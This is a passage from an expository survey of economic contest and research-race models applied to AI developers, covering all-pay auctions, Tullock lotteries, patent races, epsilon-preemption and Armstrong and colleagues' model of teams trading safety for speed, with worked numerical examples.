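Suppose five labs value a place in the market at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and there are two places. The third lab sets the threshold at 60. The first lab makes 40 on average, the second makes 20 and the others make nothing. Only the first three spend anything, so there is one more contender than there are places, as there is after the early exits in Klemperer and Bulow's natural oligopoly.

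Siegel's formula gives profits without the need to work out equilibrium bids, and when every contender values a prize equally, it also gives total spending. Suppose a single prize is worth 100 to everyone, and A would have to pay 80 to match the highest score B can afford. On average, A makes a profit of 20 and the others make nothing, so the contenders spend a total of 80. A new contender whose reach is below the threshold changes neither that total nor anyone's profit. One whose reach is above it can make the existing contenders worse off, but not better off. A more valuable prize can also make contenders worse off, because it raises the threshold.

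The formula applies only if contender m + 1 is the only one who would break even at the threshold, and if that contender's costs are still rising there. For a case where two contenders would break even at the threshold, Siegel constructs an equilibrium in which a third contender, who is very weak at high scores but has low costs at low scores, wins almost every time.

Even when the formula holds, more than m + 1 contenders may take part if their cost curves cross. In Siegel's main example, three firms compete for one monopoly. The third has expensive technology, but past investment gives it a head start that lets it reach low scores at little cost. It sometimes invests and sometimes wins, although its average profit is zero. If the head start alone gives the firm a score that its strongest rival would have to spend the full value of the prize to match, nobody invests and the firm wins.

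### When spending buys only a chance

Two equal labs together spend the whole value of the prize in the all-pay auction but only half of it in Tullock's lottery. The difference comes from decisiveness, or how strongly a small spending advantage affects the result.

A more general version of Tullock's formula has an exponent, r, that measures decisiveness:

i's chance of winning = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

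If a lab raises its spending by 1 percent, its odds of winning rise by about r percent. In the simple lottery, r = 1. When n equal labs each spend x, one more unit of spending raises a lab's chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Each lab stops adding spending when this gain, multiplied by the value of the prize V, equals the extra unit spent. Total spending is therefore r·V·(n − 1)/n.

For two labs and a prize of 100, total spending is 50 when r is 1, 75 when r is 1.5 and 100 when r is 2. When r is above 2, both labs would lose money by spending what the formula gives, so fixed bids would no longer be an equilibrium and the labs would have to randomise. With ten labs, this happens once r exceeds just 1.11. Baye and colleagues note that the contest turns into the all-pay auction as r grows without limit.

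Decisiveness therefore determines how much the number of contenders affects total spending. Going from two equal labs to ten raises total spending by 80 percent in the simple lottery and not at all in the auction. Raising the uncertainty σ in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has the opposite effect to raising r.

Weaker labs also have more reason to enter a lottery than an auction. If three labs value the prize at 100, 50 and 40, the third stays out of the auction but spends 3.3 in the lottery and wins about one time in eleven.

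The advice about barring the strongest lab therefore depends on the type of contest. In the simple lottery, labs with values of 10, 5 and 4.9 all take part and spend a total of 3.97. Without the first, the other two spend 2.47, which is more than a third less. In the auction, removing the leader raises spending by almost a third. A regulator would have to know how decisive the race was to predict whether barring the leader would raise or lower spending.

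### A contest for artificial general intelligence

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an all-pay contest. They describe AGI as AI that, like human intelligence, could be applied to all kinds of problem-solving. Their contest resembles Tullock's lottery, except that everyone may fail. If a team spends x and its rival spends y, the team succeeds with probability a·x/(b + x + y), where a is the best chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the research is.

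In Naudé and Dimitri's model, each team tries to maximise its chance of success as long as it breaks even on average. If the prize is worth V and each unit of effort costs c, a team breaks even when the two teams' combined effort equals aV/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this limit the team's competition coefficient.

Suppose the prize is 100, b is 10 and each unit of effort costs 1. Team A, with a = 0.5, has a coefficient of 40, and Team B, with a = 0.45, has a coefficient of 35. A spends 40, which gives it a 40 percent chance of success and an expected profit of zero. B would expect to lose money on any amount it spent, so it stays out. With any number of teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient enter. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely to be very large, which they find somewhat reassuring for efforts to control AGI. As evidence, they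 cite American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated at the time.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team maximises profit instead, it spends less and may let the weaker team enter. In the example, A would then spend 4.5 and B 30.5, so the weaker team would be about six times as likely to succeed. If both teams maximised profit, as contenders do in most contest models, both would enter, with A spending about 12 and B about 10. So the field is small mostly because the model assumes that teams will spend up to the point where they expect no profit.

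A second prize for a useful but lesser system makes teams spend more. If A also had up to a 50 percent chance of building a lesser system worth 20, its coefficient would rise from 40 to 50 and its chance of reaching AGI from 40 to 42 percent. Naudé and Dimitri say this makes public control more urgent. They still recommend that governments offer such prizes through public procurement, because they think higher spending would keep some teams out and a government buyer could set safety conditions and encourage teams to cooperate. They accept that this plan would in essence nationalise AGI.

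They also propose a tax on the winner that rises with how unfriendly its AGI is to human interests. In the example, a 50 percent tax that was certain to be imposed would cut A's spending from 40 to 15, and an 80 percent tax would stop A from entering. They want patent law to change as well, because the prize would be even larger if a company's AGI could patent its own inventions. Taxes would eventually need international coordination, which they consider less pressing while a handful of countries do most of the advanced research.

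The model supports the claim that a smaller prize reduces spending, but it offers little evidence about safety, because its teams choose only how much to spend. Naudé and Dimitri take the link between competition and carelessness from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Naudé and Dimitri's graduated tax would reward care only if a government could measure friendliness reliably and could still collect the tax after an unfriendly AGI had appeared.

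## When does a small lead settle a research race?

A head start helps in a research race only if past work makes success more likely now. In the simplest models, past work has no effect on the chance of success, so no contender can be ahead of another.

### Races without memory

In Loury's model, a lab pays a lump sum x at the start. This gives it a constant hazard rate h(x). Let V be the value of the prize, a the combined hazard rate of the lab's rivals, and r the interest rate (no longer the measure of decisiveness). The lab's expected profit is:

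V·h(x)/(r + h(x) + a) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, change one assumption. The lab now pays x per unit of time until somebody makes the discovery, and its expected profit becomes:

(V·h(x) − x)/(r + h(x) + a)

An extra rival raises a, which makes a lab's spending less likely to win the prize. In Loury's model the spending costs as much as before, so each lab spends less. In Lee and Wilde's model the extra rival also ends the race sooner, so the lab stops paying sooner. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) explains why the lab then works harder. The lab raises its hazard rate until the cost of a little more equals the prize minus the lab's expected profit from staying in the race. The lab gives up that expected profit when it wins. More rivals reduce the expected profit, so the lab has more to gain by winning now.

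The table shows both effects for a prize of 100 and an interest rate of zero, when costs rise with the square of the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 20 percent a year costs 12.5 up front in Loury's version and 6.67 a year in Lee and Wilde's. These costs are set so that two labs work equally hard in both versions.

| Labs | Yearly rate per lab, paid up front | Time to discovery | Spending per lab | Yearly rate per lab, paid as a flow | Time to discovery | Average spending per lab |
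|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30 months | 12.5 | 20% | 30 months | 16.7 |
| 3 | 19% | 21 months | 11.1 | 24% | 17 months | 13.3 |
| 5 | 16% | 15 months | 8.0 | 27% | 9 months | 8.9 |
| 10 | 12% | 10 months | 4.5 | 28% | 4 months | 4.7 |

In both versions, the first discovery comes sooner when there are more labs. Vickers points out that the results on effort conflict less than they seem to, because one is about a lump sum and the other is about a rate of spending. In the example, when labs pay as they go, each lab spends at a faster rate in a race of ten than in a race of two, but the race is so much shorter that each spends less in total.

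AI developers have both up-front costs like those in Loury's model, such as buying a data centre, and ongoing costs like those in Lee and Wilde's, such as salaries and rented computing power. Vickers sketches a model with both and finds that, under some simplifying assumptions, extra rivals either raise both kinds of spending or lower both.

Rivalry can also delay the start of a race. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms that each decide when to make a single irreversible investment in research, while the value of the patent fluctuates. The first firm to invest is the only one doing research until the second invests, after which both are equally likely to succeed. In some cases, one firm invests early to get ahead of the other. In others, both hold back because each knows that investing would prompt the other to invest too, and research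 begins later than it would with a single firm.

Vickers argues that models without memory are not really models of races, because past work counts for nothing in them and a lab has no reason to care how far its rivals have got. In these models, each lab's luck is also independent of the others'. If every lab were following the same path to the same discovery, a lab that was behind would have to overtake those ahead of it to get there first.

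### How a small head start can end a race

In the model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a lab's hazard rate depends on its experience, the total time it has spent on the research. Two labs work at the same fixed pace, but one starts earlier. Under certain conditions, an arbitrarily small head start makes the rival drop out, a result called epsilon-preemption.

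Suppose the prize is worth 100 and research costs 2.5 a month. A lab cannot succeed in its first 12 months, and after that it has a hazard rate of 5 percent a month. A lab on its own would spend 30 on the first year and an average of 50 on the search that follows, leaving an average profit of 20. If two labs started together and both stayed to the end, the search would take half as long on average, so each would spend 30 and then an average of 25. Each would win the prize half the time, for an average loss of 5.

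Now suppose A starts one month before B. Money already spent no longer affects the decision to continue, so a lab's prospects improve as it gains experience. After about a month and a half of work, A would expect to profit from continuing even if B never left. B reaches the same point about two months later. In the meantime, A is certain to stay and B would lose money by staying to the end, so B must leave.

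Both labs can work this out in advance. A will not leave in the first month and a half, because it knows that B will soon quit. B therefore cannot drive A out early and has no reason to spend anything on a race it will have to abandon, so it never starts. A head start of a single day would have the same effect, because A would still be the first to break even.

B drops out even though it would have had a 48 percent chance of winning if both had stayed. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish winning by luck from leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader in experience. B could win by luck but cannot leapfrog, because every month that adds to its experience adds as much to A's.

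The result depends on several conditions:

- The prize must be large enough to reward one lab but too small to reward two that both stay to the end. If both could profit, neither would leave.
- The laggard must have no way to overtake.
- Each lab must know how much experience the other has.
- Neither lab can bind itself to stay. If B could do so, A would be the one to leave, despite its lead.
- A lab that stops cannot come back.

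### Two stages and a chance to overtake

Leapfrogging becomes possible if the research has two stages. A lab that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first, which puts it ahead in the race as a whole.

Suppose that the final prize is worth 10, and that a lab's hazard rate is 0.3 a year in each stage, however long it has been there. The first stage costs 1.2 a year and the second costs 1 a year. The interest rate is 0.1. Fudenberg and colleagues' formulas then give the value of each position, starting from the end:

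- A lab alone in the second stage can expect (0.3 × 10 − 1)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 5.
- If both labs are in the second stage, each can expect (0.3 × 10 − 1)/(0.1 + 0.6) = 2.86.
- If only one lab has finished the first stage, the other would pay 1.2 a year for a 0.3 chance of reaching a position worth 2.86. That chance is worth only 0.86, so the other lab quits.
- While both labs are in the first stage, each is therefore competing for a position worth 5, and can expect (0.3 × 5 − 1.2)/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.43.

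Both labs compete in the first stage because the loser can quit halfway through the race. If both had to continue until one won the final prize, each would lose 0.17 on average.

In this example, a head start in the first stage gives no advantage because experience does not raise the hazard rate. When experience does raise it, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the follower may drop out at once, compete for a limited time, or stay for good unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough. A lab with a lot of first-stage experience may also stay in the race when its rival moves on to the second stage. In the example, it would stay if its first-stage hazard rate were above 0.42. A follower therefore gains most from an early breakthrough, before the leader has enough experience to make staying in the race worthwhile.

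Dividing a race into several stages does not always give the lab that is behind a chance to catch up. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if labs can also choose how hard to work, they may compete so fiercely in the first stage that they use up the expected gains from winning it. A small head start would then be decisive again.

### When rivals see each other's progress late

A lab can also catch up without luck if its rival sees its progress only after a delay. In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, a discovery takes a fixed number of steps. Each month a lab can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of last month but not what its rival is doing now. If both finish in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

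Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15. A has one step left and B has two. If A were sure B would give up, A would take one step, but then B could draw level by taking two. If A were sure B would take two steps, A would also take two and win, and B would have wasted its money.

Both labs must therefore randomise. Trying to catch up costs B 15, and drawing level is worth 50, so B breaks even on trying if A takes the single step 30 percent of the time. A does equally well at either speed if B gives up 80 percent of the time. B therefore tries in 20 percent of races, draws level in 6 percent and wins in 3 percent.

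A lab that is two or more steps behind always gives up, because a single month of hidden effort can't bring it level. Labs that are level both run at full speed when six or fewer steps remain. When more remain, they choose their speeds at random until one pulls ahead. The race then starts with a burst of effort that on average uses up all the profit, after which a single lab continues at the cheapest pace. If the prize doubled, level labs would both run at full speed with up to twelve steps to go instead of six, and the discovery would cost more because both labs would be doing the same work.

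If labs saw each other's progress every two weeks instead of every month, and could go only half as far in that time, the largest lead that a laggard would try to close would be half as big. As the delay between observations shrinks to nothing, so does this maximum lead, and the model returns to epsilon-preemption. Better information about rivals therefore makes a small lead more decisive. AI developers can study each other's released models but not the ones still in training. This gives a laggard some hope of catching up unseen and makes it harder for rivals to agree on a common pace.

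### Leads that are not measured in distance

Labs may also differ in how much they value the prize and how efficiently they work. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two such labs that take turns, see every move and choose how far to advance each turn. They find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

The boundaries that produce this result are easy to calculate if interest is ignored. Suppose that A and B both value the prize at 100, and that moving d steps in one turn costs (d + 1)². Moving one step per turn is cheapest, at 4 per step, so a lab without rivals could start up to 25 steps away without losing money. In a single turn, a lab could cover at most 9 steps without losing money.

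A lab within 9 steps of the finish is therefore safe from any rival more than 9 steps away. The rival cannot afford to finish in one turn, and if it came within 9 steps, the other lab would finish at once. From 9 steps away, the rest of the race costs 36, so a lab could spend up to 64 on a single move into the safe area. That would take it 7 steps, so the next boundary is at 16 steps. Repeating the calculation gives further boundaries at 21, 24 and 25.

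If the labs are on opposite sides of a boundary, the one further from the finish gives up and the other continues at its own pace. If no boundary separates them, whichever moves first jumps across the next one and its rival gives up. Suppose both are 12 steps from the finish and A moves first. A spends 16 to jump 3 steps, then 36 on 9 single steps, for a total of 52. Without a rival, it would have spent 48. Competition changes only A's first move, which adds 4 to its spending, and B spends nothing.

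A lab that values the prize more can be further from the finish and still make its rival quit. If B valued the prize at 49, its boundaries would be at 6, 10 and 12 steps, and it would give up from 11 steps away even if A were 16 steps away. Lower research costs help a lab in a similar way, and so does greater patience when there is interest to pay.

Vickers also examines a race in which one lab wants only to stop the other. Suppose A is 22 steps from a prize worth 100. If B wanted the same prize, it would have to be within 21 steps of the finish to be sure of making A give up. If B cared nothing for the prize but would lose 100 if A won it, B could do so from up to 27 steps away. B can be further back in this case because it only has to be able to move far enough to make A's effort pointless, not to finish. Once A has given up, neither lab does any more research.

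This enmity is unusual because B is indifferent between succeeding and nobody succeeding. It stops the race instead of making it more dangerous, but only because each lab knows both labs' exact positions in the race and neither can gain speed by giving up safety.

### Effort when the contenders are level

Under epsilon-preemption, a small lead is enough to make the laggard drop out. When each stage is uncertain and labs choose how hard to work, the laggard stays in the race but makes less effort. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find this in a two-stage race between two firms. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Doraszelski explains that a firm in such a race has more to gain from its next success when it is nearer the end. Only the final success brings the prize, which earlier successes just make more likely.

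Vickers calculates the labs' efforts in a three-stage race. In the table, the prize is worth 1 and effort is a lab's hazard rate for completing its current stage. The cost per unit of time is half the square of that rate.

| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
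| 2 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Combined effort is highest when the labs are level and both are close to the finish. At that point the race matches Lee and Wilde's two-lab model. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. If the follower has three stages left instead of two, the leader works less than half as hard, because it is in little danger of losing.

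The follower never quits in this model, because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. If research had a large minimum cost, such as the price of a training run, a follower who is far behind might drop out.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reach similar conclusions about a race in which only the gap between the contenders matters. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Vickers solves a version of this contest in which the prize goes to the first lab to get a set number of stages ahead. A lab that leads by one stage has a two-in-three chance of completing the next stage first. The chance is four in five with a lead of two stages and eight in nine with a lead of three. Leads therefore tend to grow, which economists call increasing dominance. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found the same order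 of effort in a laboratory experiment, with tied players investing most and followers least.

### When the laggard works harder

Doraszelski doubts that real races are usually over once one firm falls behind. One of his examples is the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The project brought forward its target date and sped up its work, but Celera, the initial underdog, still completed a draft first, in 2000.

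In his model, a firm's hazard rate depends on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge, part of which it forgets each year. In the simplest case, a firm with a knowledge stock of 0.4 has a hazard rate of 40 percent a year even with no further effort, so it can ease off. Each unit of effort adds to that rate. A rival with a stock of 0.1 has a rate of only 10 percent without effort, and in equilibrium it works harder than the leader.

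Doraszelski's model differs from the staged races in that a firm's past work can still bring it success while it rests. In a staged race, finishing a stage brings a lab closer to the prize, but the lab must keep working to have any chance of winning.

Doraszelski's result holds when extra knowledge has constant or diminishing returns. If the returns increase, the laggard may work less than the leader early on. For example, if the hazard rate depends on the square of the knowledge stock, raising the stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 3 percentage points to the annual hazard rate, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 9, so the leader has more reason to invest. In Doraszelski's example, the laggard is sure to work harder only once the two stocks add up to about 0.64. AI development may also have increasing returns if better AI systems speed up the research that improves them, which would make an early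 lead harder to close.

A firm with enough knowledge of its own may also respond to a rival's progress by working harder, because when the rival is likely to finish soon, the firm will not have to keep up its effort for long. Labs in Lee and Wilde's model work harder for the same reason.

Doraszelski also finds that, for a given total of knowledge, the two firms together spend most when one is ahead rather than level with the other, unless the returns to knowledge are increasing. He had to solve the model numerically for particular parameter values, so these results are less general than proven results would be.

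### Races with more than two contenders

Most of these results have been worked out only for two contenders. This is true of all three models by Fudenberg and colleagues, the models of Grossman and Shapiro, Weeds, and Doraszelski, and Vickers's calculations of effort in staged races. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's allow any number of labs, and Vickers says the theorem behind the boundaries in the turn-by-turn race he modelled with Harris extends easily to any number.

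The same arithmetic extends the two-stage example to any number of labs. Each lab gains more from staying in the first stage than it spends, and quits as soon as a rival finishes that stage. With n labs, the value of competing is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3n), which is 0.43 for two labs, 0.30 for three and 0.10 for ten. Extra labs shorten only the first stage, from 20 months on average with two labs to 4 months with ten. The second stage still takes 40 months, because only one lab is left.

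Epsilon-preemption probably extends to races that can support more than one lab. If research in the earlier example cost 2 a month instead of 2.5, two labs that both stayed to the end would each make 6 on average, but three would each lose 4. If three labs started a day apart, the first two would break even before the third, so the third should drop out by the same reasoning as before. A small lead would then matter most between the last lab the prize can support and the next one, here the second and third, and very little between the first two.

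The number of contenders has a different effect when labs can hide a breakthrough and choose when to reveal it. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), a firm that has made a breakthrough can improve it in secret before patenting it, but risks losing everything to a rival that patents first. This risk grows with the number of competitors and can make firms patent too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani fit their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, when four firms competed, and estimate that research should have lasted 43 percent longer to benefit society most. Weakening patents would have raised welfare by only 5 percent if all four firms had remained, but by 46 percent if patents had been weakened until the industry could support just two firms, mostly because each firm would have had fewer rivals to fear.

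## Do more teams mean less safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, published as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, teams choose how careful to be instead of how much to spend.

Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

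The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which closes the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if µ = 1, but only a sixth of it if µ = 6.

Suppose µ = 1, e = 0.5, and teams A and B have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. How careful each team is depends on what it knows.

### When nobody knows any capability

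Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is e·s and the cut brings in e·s·ε/µ. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε. That matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/n. The two are equal when:

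s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

Extra teams reduce safety here because each team is less likely to bear the risk its own carelessness creates. With two teams, a careless one wins and bears the added risk half the time. With five, this happens only a fifth of the time, but the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Doubling the number of teams has the same effect as doubling their enmity.

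In the example, en = 1, so A and B both choose full safety. If three weaker teams joined them, all five would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 60 percent.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now a team can choose its safety level based on its capability, x. More capable teams get higher scores, so the team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). If it cuts safety by ε, the added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε times that probability.

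The cut also lets the team overtake rivals that are slightly stronger. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, two teams whose capabilities differ by a small amount d have scores that differ by only (1 − s′)d. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger. The chance that the best rival is in that range is (n − 1)x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1) times its width, and overtaking it is again worth e·s. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling terms leaves:

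e·s·(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

The solution is a straight line:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

A team again chooses full safety if this value exceeds 1. In the example, A chooses a safety level of 0.53 and B chooses 0.4. A wins, with a 47 percent risk of disaster. With three weaker teams in the race, A would choose 0.27 and the risk would be 73 percent.

### When every capability is public

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as the first amount is no larger than the second. The highest safety that the leader can afford is therefore:

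s = Δ/e

or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

A leads B by 0.2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. If A chose 0.5, B could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to B, compared with 0.25 for letting A win. At 0.4, winning and letting A win are both worth 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to overtake.

Three extra teams weaker than B would change nothing, much as a third lab with a low enough value changes nothing in the all-pay auction. But a newcomer may be stronger than B, and the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give this narrowing as the reason a larger field invests less in safety.

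### How much risk extra teams add

The overall risk of disaster is the winner's risk averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Armstrong and colleagues obtain these formulas:

- **No capability known:** 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.
- **Own capability known:** 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K), where K = en − e + 1. If µ is larger than K, the risk is K^n/((n + 1)µ^n).
- **All capabilities public:** 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is larger than e, add (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

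For µ = 1, they give:

| Enmity | Teams | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, the risk rises as the number of teams grows, and most of the increase comes from the first teams to join. With e = 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, while a tenth raises it from 89 to 90 percent.

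In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team were fully careful, so the teams give up safety without improving anyone's chance of winning. With e = 1 and no information, each of two teams has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both could commit to full safety. With five teams, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and looking for agreements that would move them away from the equilibrium. In a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, having more firms can also make the race riskier when they could all suffer the same catastrophe.

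### When extra teams make the race safer

However, adding teams can reduce the risk in the model if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. The table shows the risk for µ = 6 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 3.8% | 33% |
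| 20 | 40% | 46% | 52% |

When teams know only their own capability, those below K = en − e + 1 cut corners and those above it are fully safe. A disaster can therefore happen only if the winner, and so every other team, is below K. With two teams, K is 1.5, a quarter of the way up the range, so both fall below it one time in 16. With five teams, K rises to 3, so each team is twice as likely to cut corners, but all five fall below 3 only one time in 32. When they do, the most capable of the five is usually close to 3, so it tends to take less risk than the more capable of two teams below 1.5 would.

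The exception is narrow because K goes up by 0.5 with every new team, while the benefit of drawing the winner from a larger group eventually runs out. In this example the risk is lowest with five teams, and it is higher with ten than with two. More enmity (a higher e) also makes the exception rarer. If e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, but if e = 1, µ has to pass about 7.3.

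Even where splitting up teams would help, a regulator would have to keep each new team from knowing how strong the others were. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that the members of a divided team would remember how strong their former teammates were. Their results give little support for adding developers to improve safety.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The race is at least as safe when no team knows any team's capability as when teams know their own or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak expects to lose, so cutting safety will probably not hurt it, and the cut raises its small chance of winning by a large proportion. Slightly stronger teams must then cut their own safety to stay ahead, which puts the same pressure on the teams above them. Even a team with the highest possible capability, x = µ, chooses no more safety than it would if no capabilities were known.

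Making every capability public lets a leader who is far ahead be fully careful, but it forces a leader with a close rival to take risks. At high µ the second effect dominates. If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ^n. If capabilities are public, a disaster requires only that the top two teams be close together, which has a probability that falls as 1/µ. For two teams with e = 0.5, doubling µ from 6 to 12 cuts the risk by three quarters when capabilities are private but only by about half when they are public.

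The abstract of the 2013 report states without qualification that danger increases as teams learn more about each other. The body of the report is more careful, and says that public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. For two teams with an enmity of no more than about 0.62, the formulas put the dividing line at:

µ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

Below this value, public information is safer. The threshold is 1.67 when e = 0.5 and 4.07 when e = 0.1, so friendlier teams have more to gain from openness. When e is above 0.62, the threshold is lower than this formula gives, and at e = 1 public information is never safer than private.

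Lowering enmity reduces risk much less when capabilities are private than when they are public. Suppose there are two teams and µ = 1. Reducing enmity e from 1 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 67 to 10 percent if capabilities are public, but only to 39 percent if they are private. At e = 0.01 the private risk is still 34 percent. A very weak team has almost nothing to lose by cutting corners, so even slight enmity leads it to do so, which puts pressure on stronger teams to cut corners too. This pressure disappears only when enmity is exactly zero, because then no team cares who wins.

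That weakens the report's advice on trust, which it sums up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Trust helps most if the teams also know their positions in the race.

The formulas leave out the effect of secrecy on trust. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if teams widely believed that ignorance was safer, they might become secretive and find it harder to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote. A small loss of trust would cancel the safety benefit of private information. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, moving from public to private information reduces the risk from 23 to 19 percent. If the secrecy also raised e to 0.7, the risk would be 24 percent.

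### A race with luck in it

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls this a strong assumption, because research always involves some luck. It instead uses a contest success function for two states, in which a score lead of d multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(m·d), where m measures the decisiveness of a lead. The 2013 model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

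Luck makes the race safer because cutting safety does less to improve a team's chance of winning. With two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent if the leading team always wins. Luck matters more as m falls. At m = 6, a team with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time, and the risk falls to 35 percent. At m = 3, a team with the same lead wins 82 percent of the time, and the risk is 12 percent. At m = 2, both teams choose full safety.

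Decisiveness also determines whether the number of teams matters. If the same function applies to any number of teams and m is 1 or less, every team's best choice is full safety, no matter how many rivals it has or what they do. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by less than 1 percent of what it was, but reduces the value of winning by at least 1 percent, so the team ends up worse off. But without luck, the race always becomes dangerous once there are enough teams.

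The most important objection to a general rule that more teams mean less safety is that the rule holds only if cutting corners improves a team's odds by enough. In the example at m = 1, dropping every precaution would multiply the odds of winning by 2.7, which is still too small an advantage to tempt any team. How much speed developers could gain this way is an empirical question that cannot be settled with the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that decisiveness also affects whether public information is safer than private information.

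### Risk from the losing teams

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, a losing team could also run a dangerous test or release an unsafe system, so Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from a half to 1.

For two teams without information, and with no luck in the race, the equilibrium becomes:

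s = µ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e))/(2e)

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50 percent when only the winner's care matters to 75 percent when both teams' care counts equally. In the second case, a team's own care protects only part of the prize it might win, and the rest depends on its rival's care. Economists call this a public-good problem because each team would like the other to provide the safety.

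This change makes the number of teams matter more. If five teams all counted equally, the same reasoning would raise the risk from 80 to 96 percent. Accounting for luck and for dangerous losers therefore moves the 2013 estimates in opposite directions, and nobody can say whether those estimates are too high or too low without measuring both.

### Choosing safety only once

In the model, each team picks one level of safety and keeps it until the race ends. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a 2017 online discussion of the paper, objected that real developers can change course. A laboratory's leaders might invest far more in safety if they came to believe their current work could threaten human survival. The commenter therefore doubted that a team's knowledge of its own progress would increase the danger. The objection is weaker against the result about knowing rivals' progress.

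Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, and they say a more refined model could follow this process over time. The outcome can be different when teams move repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose their speed at every date, and the threat of racing later can give them a reason to hold back now. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't make such threats, and the model probably underestimates what a small group of rivals could achieve by watching each other.

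### What a precaution costs

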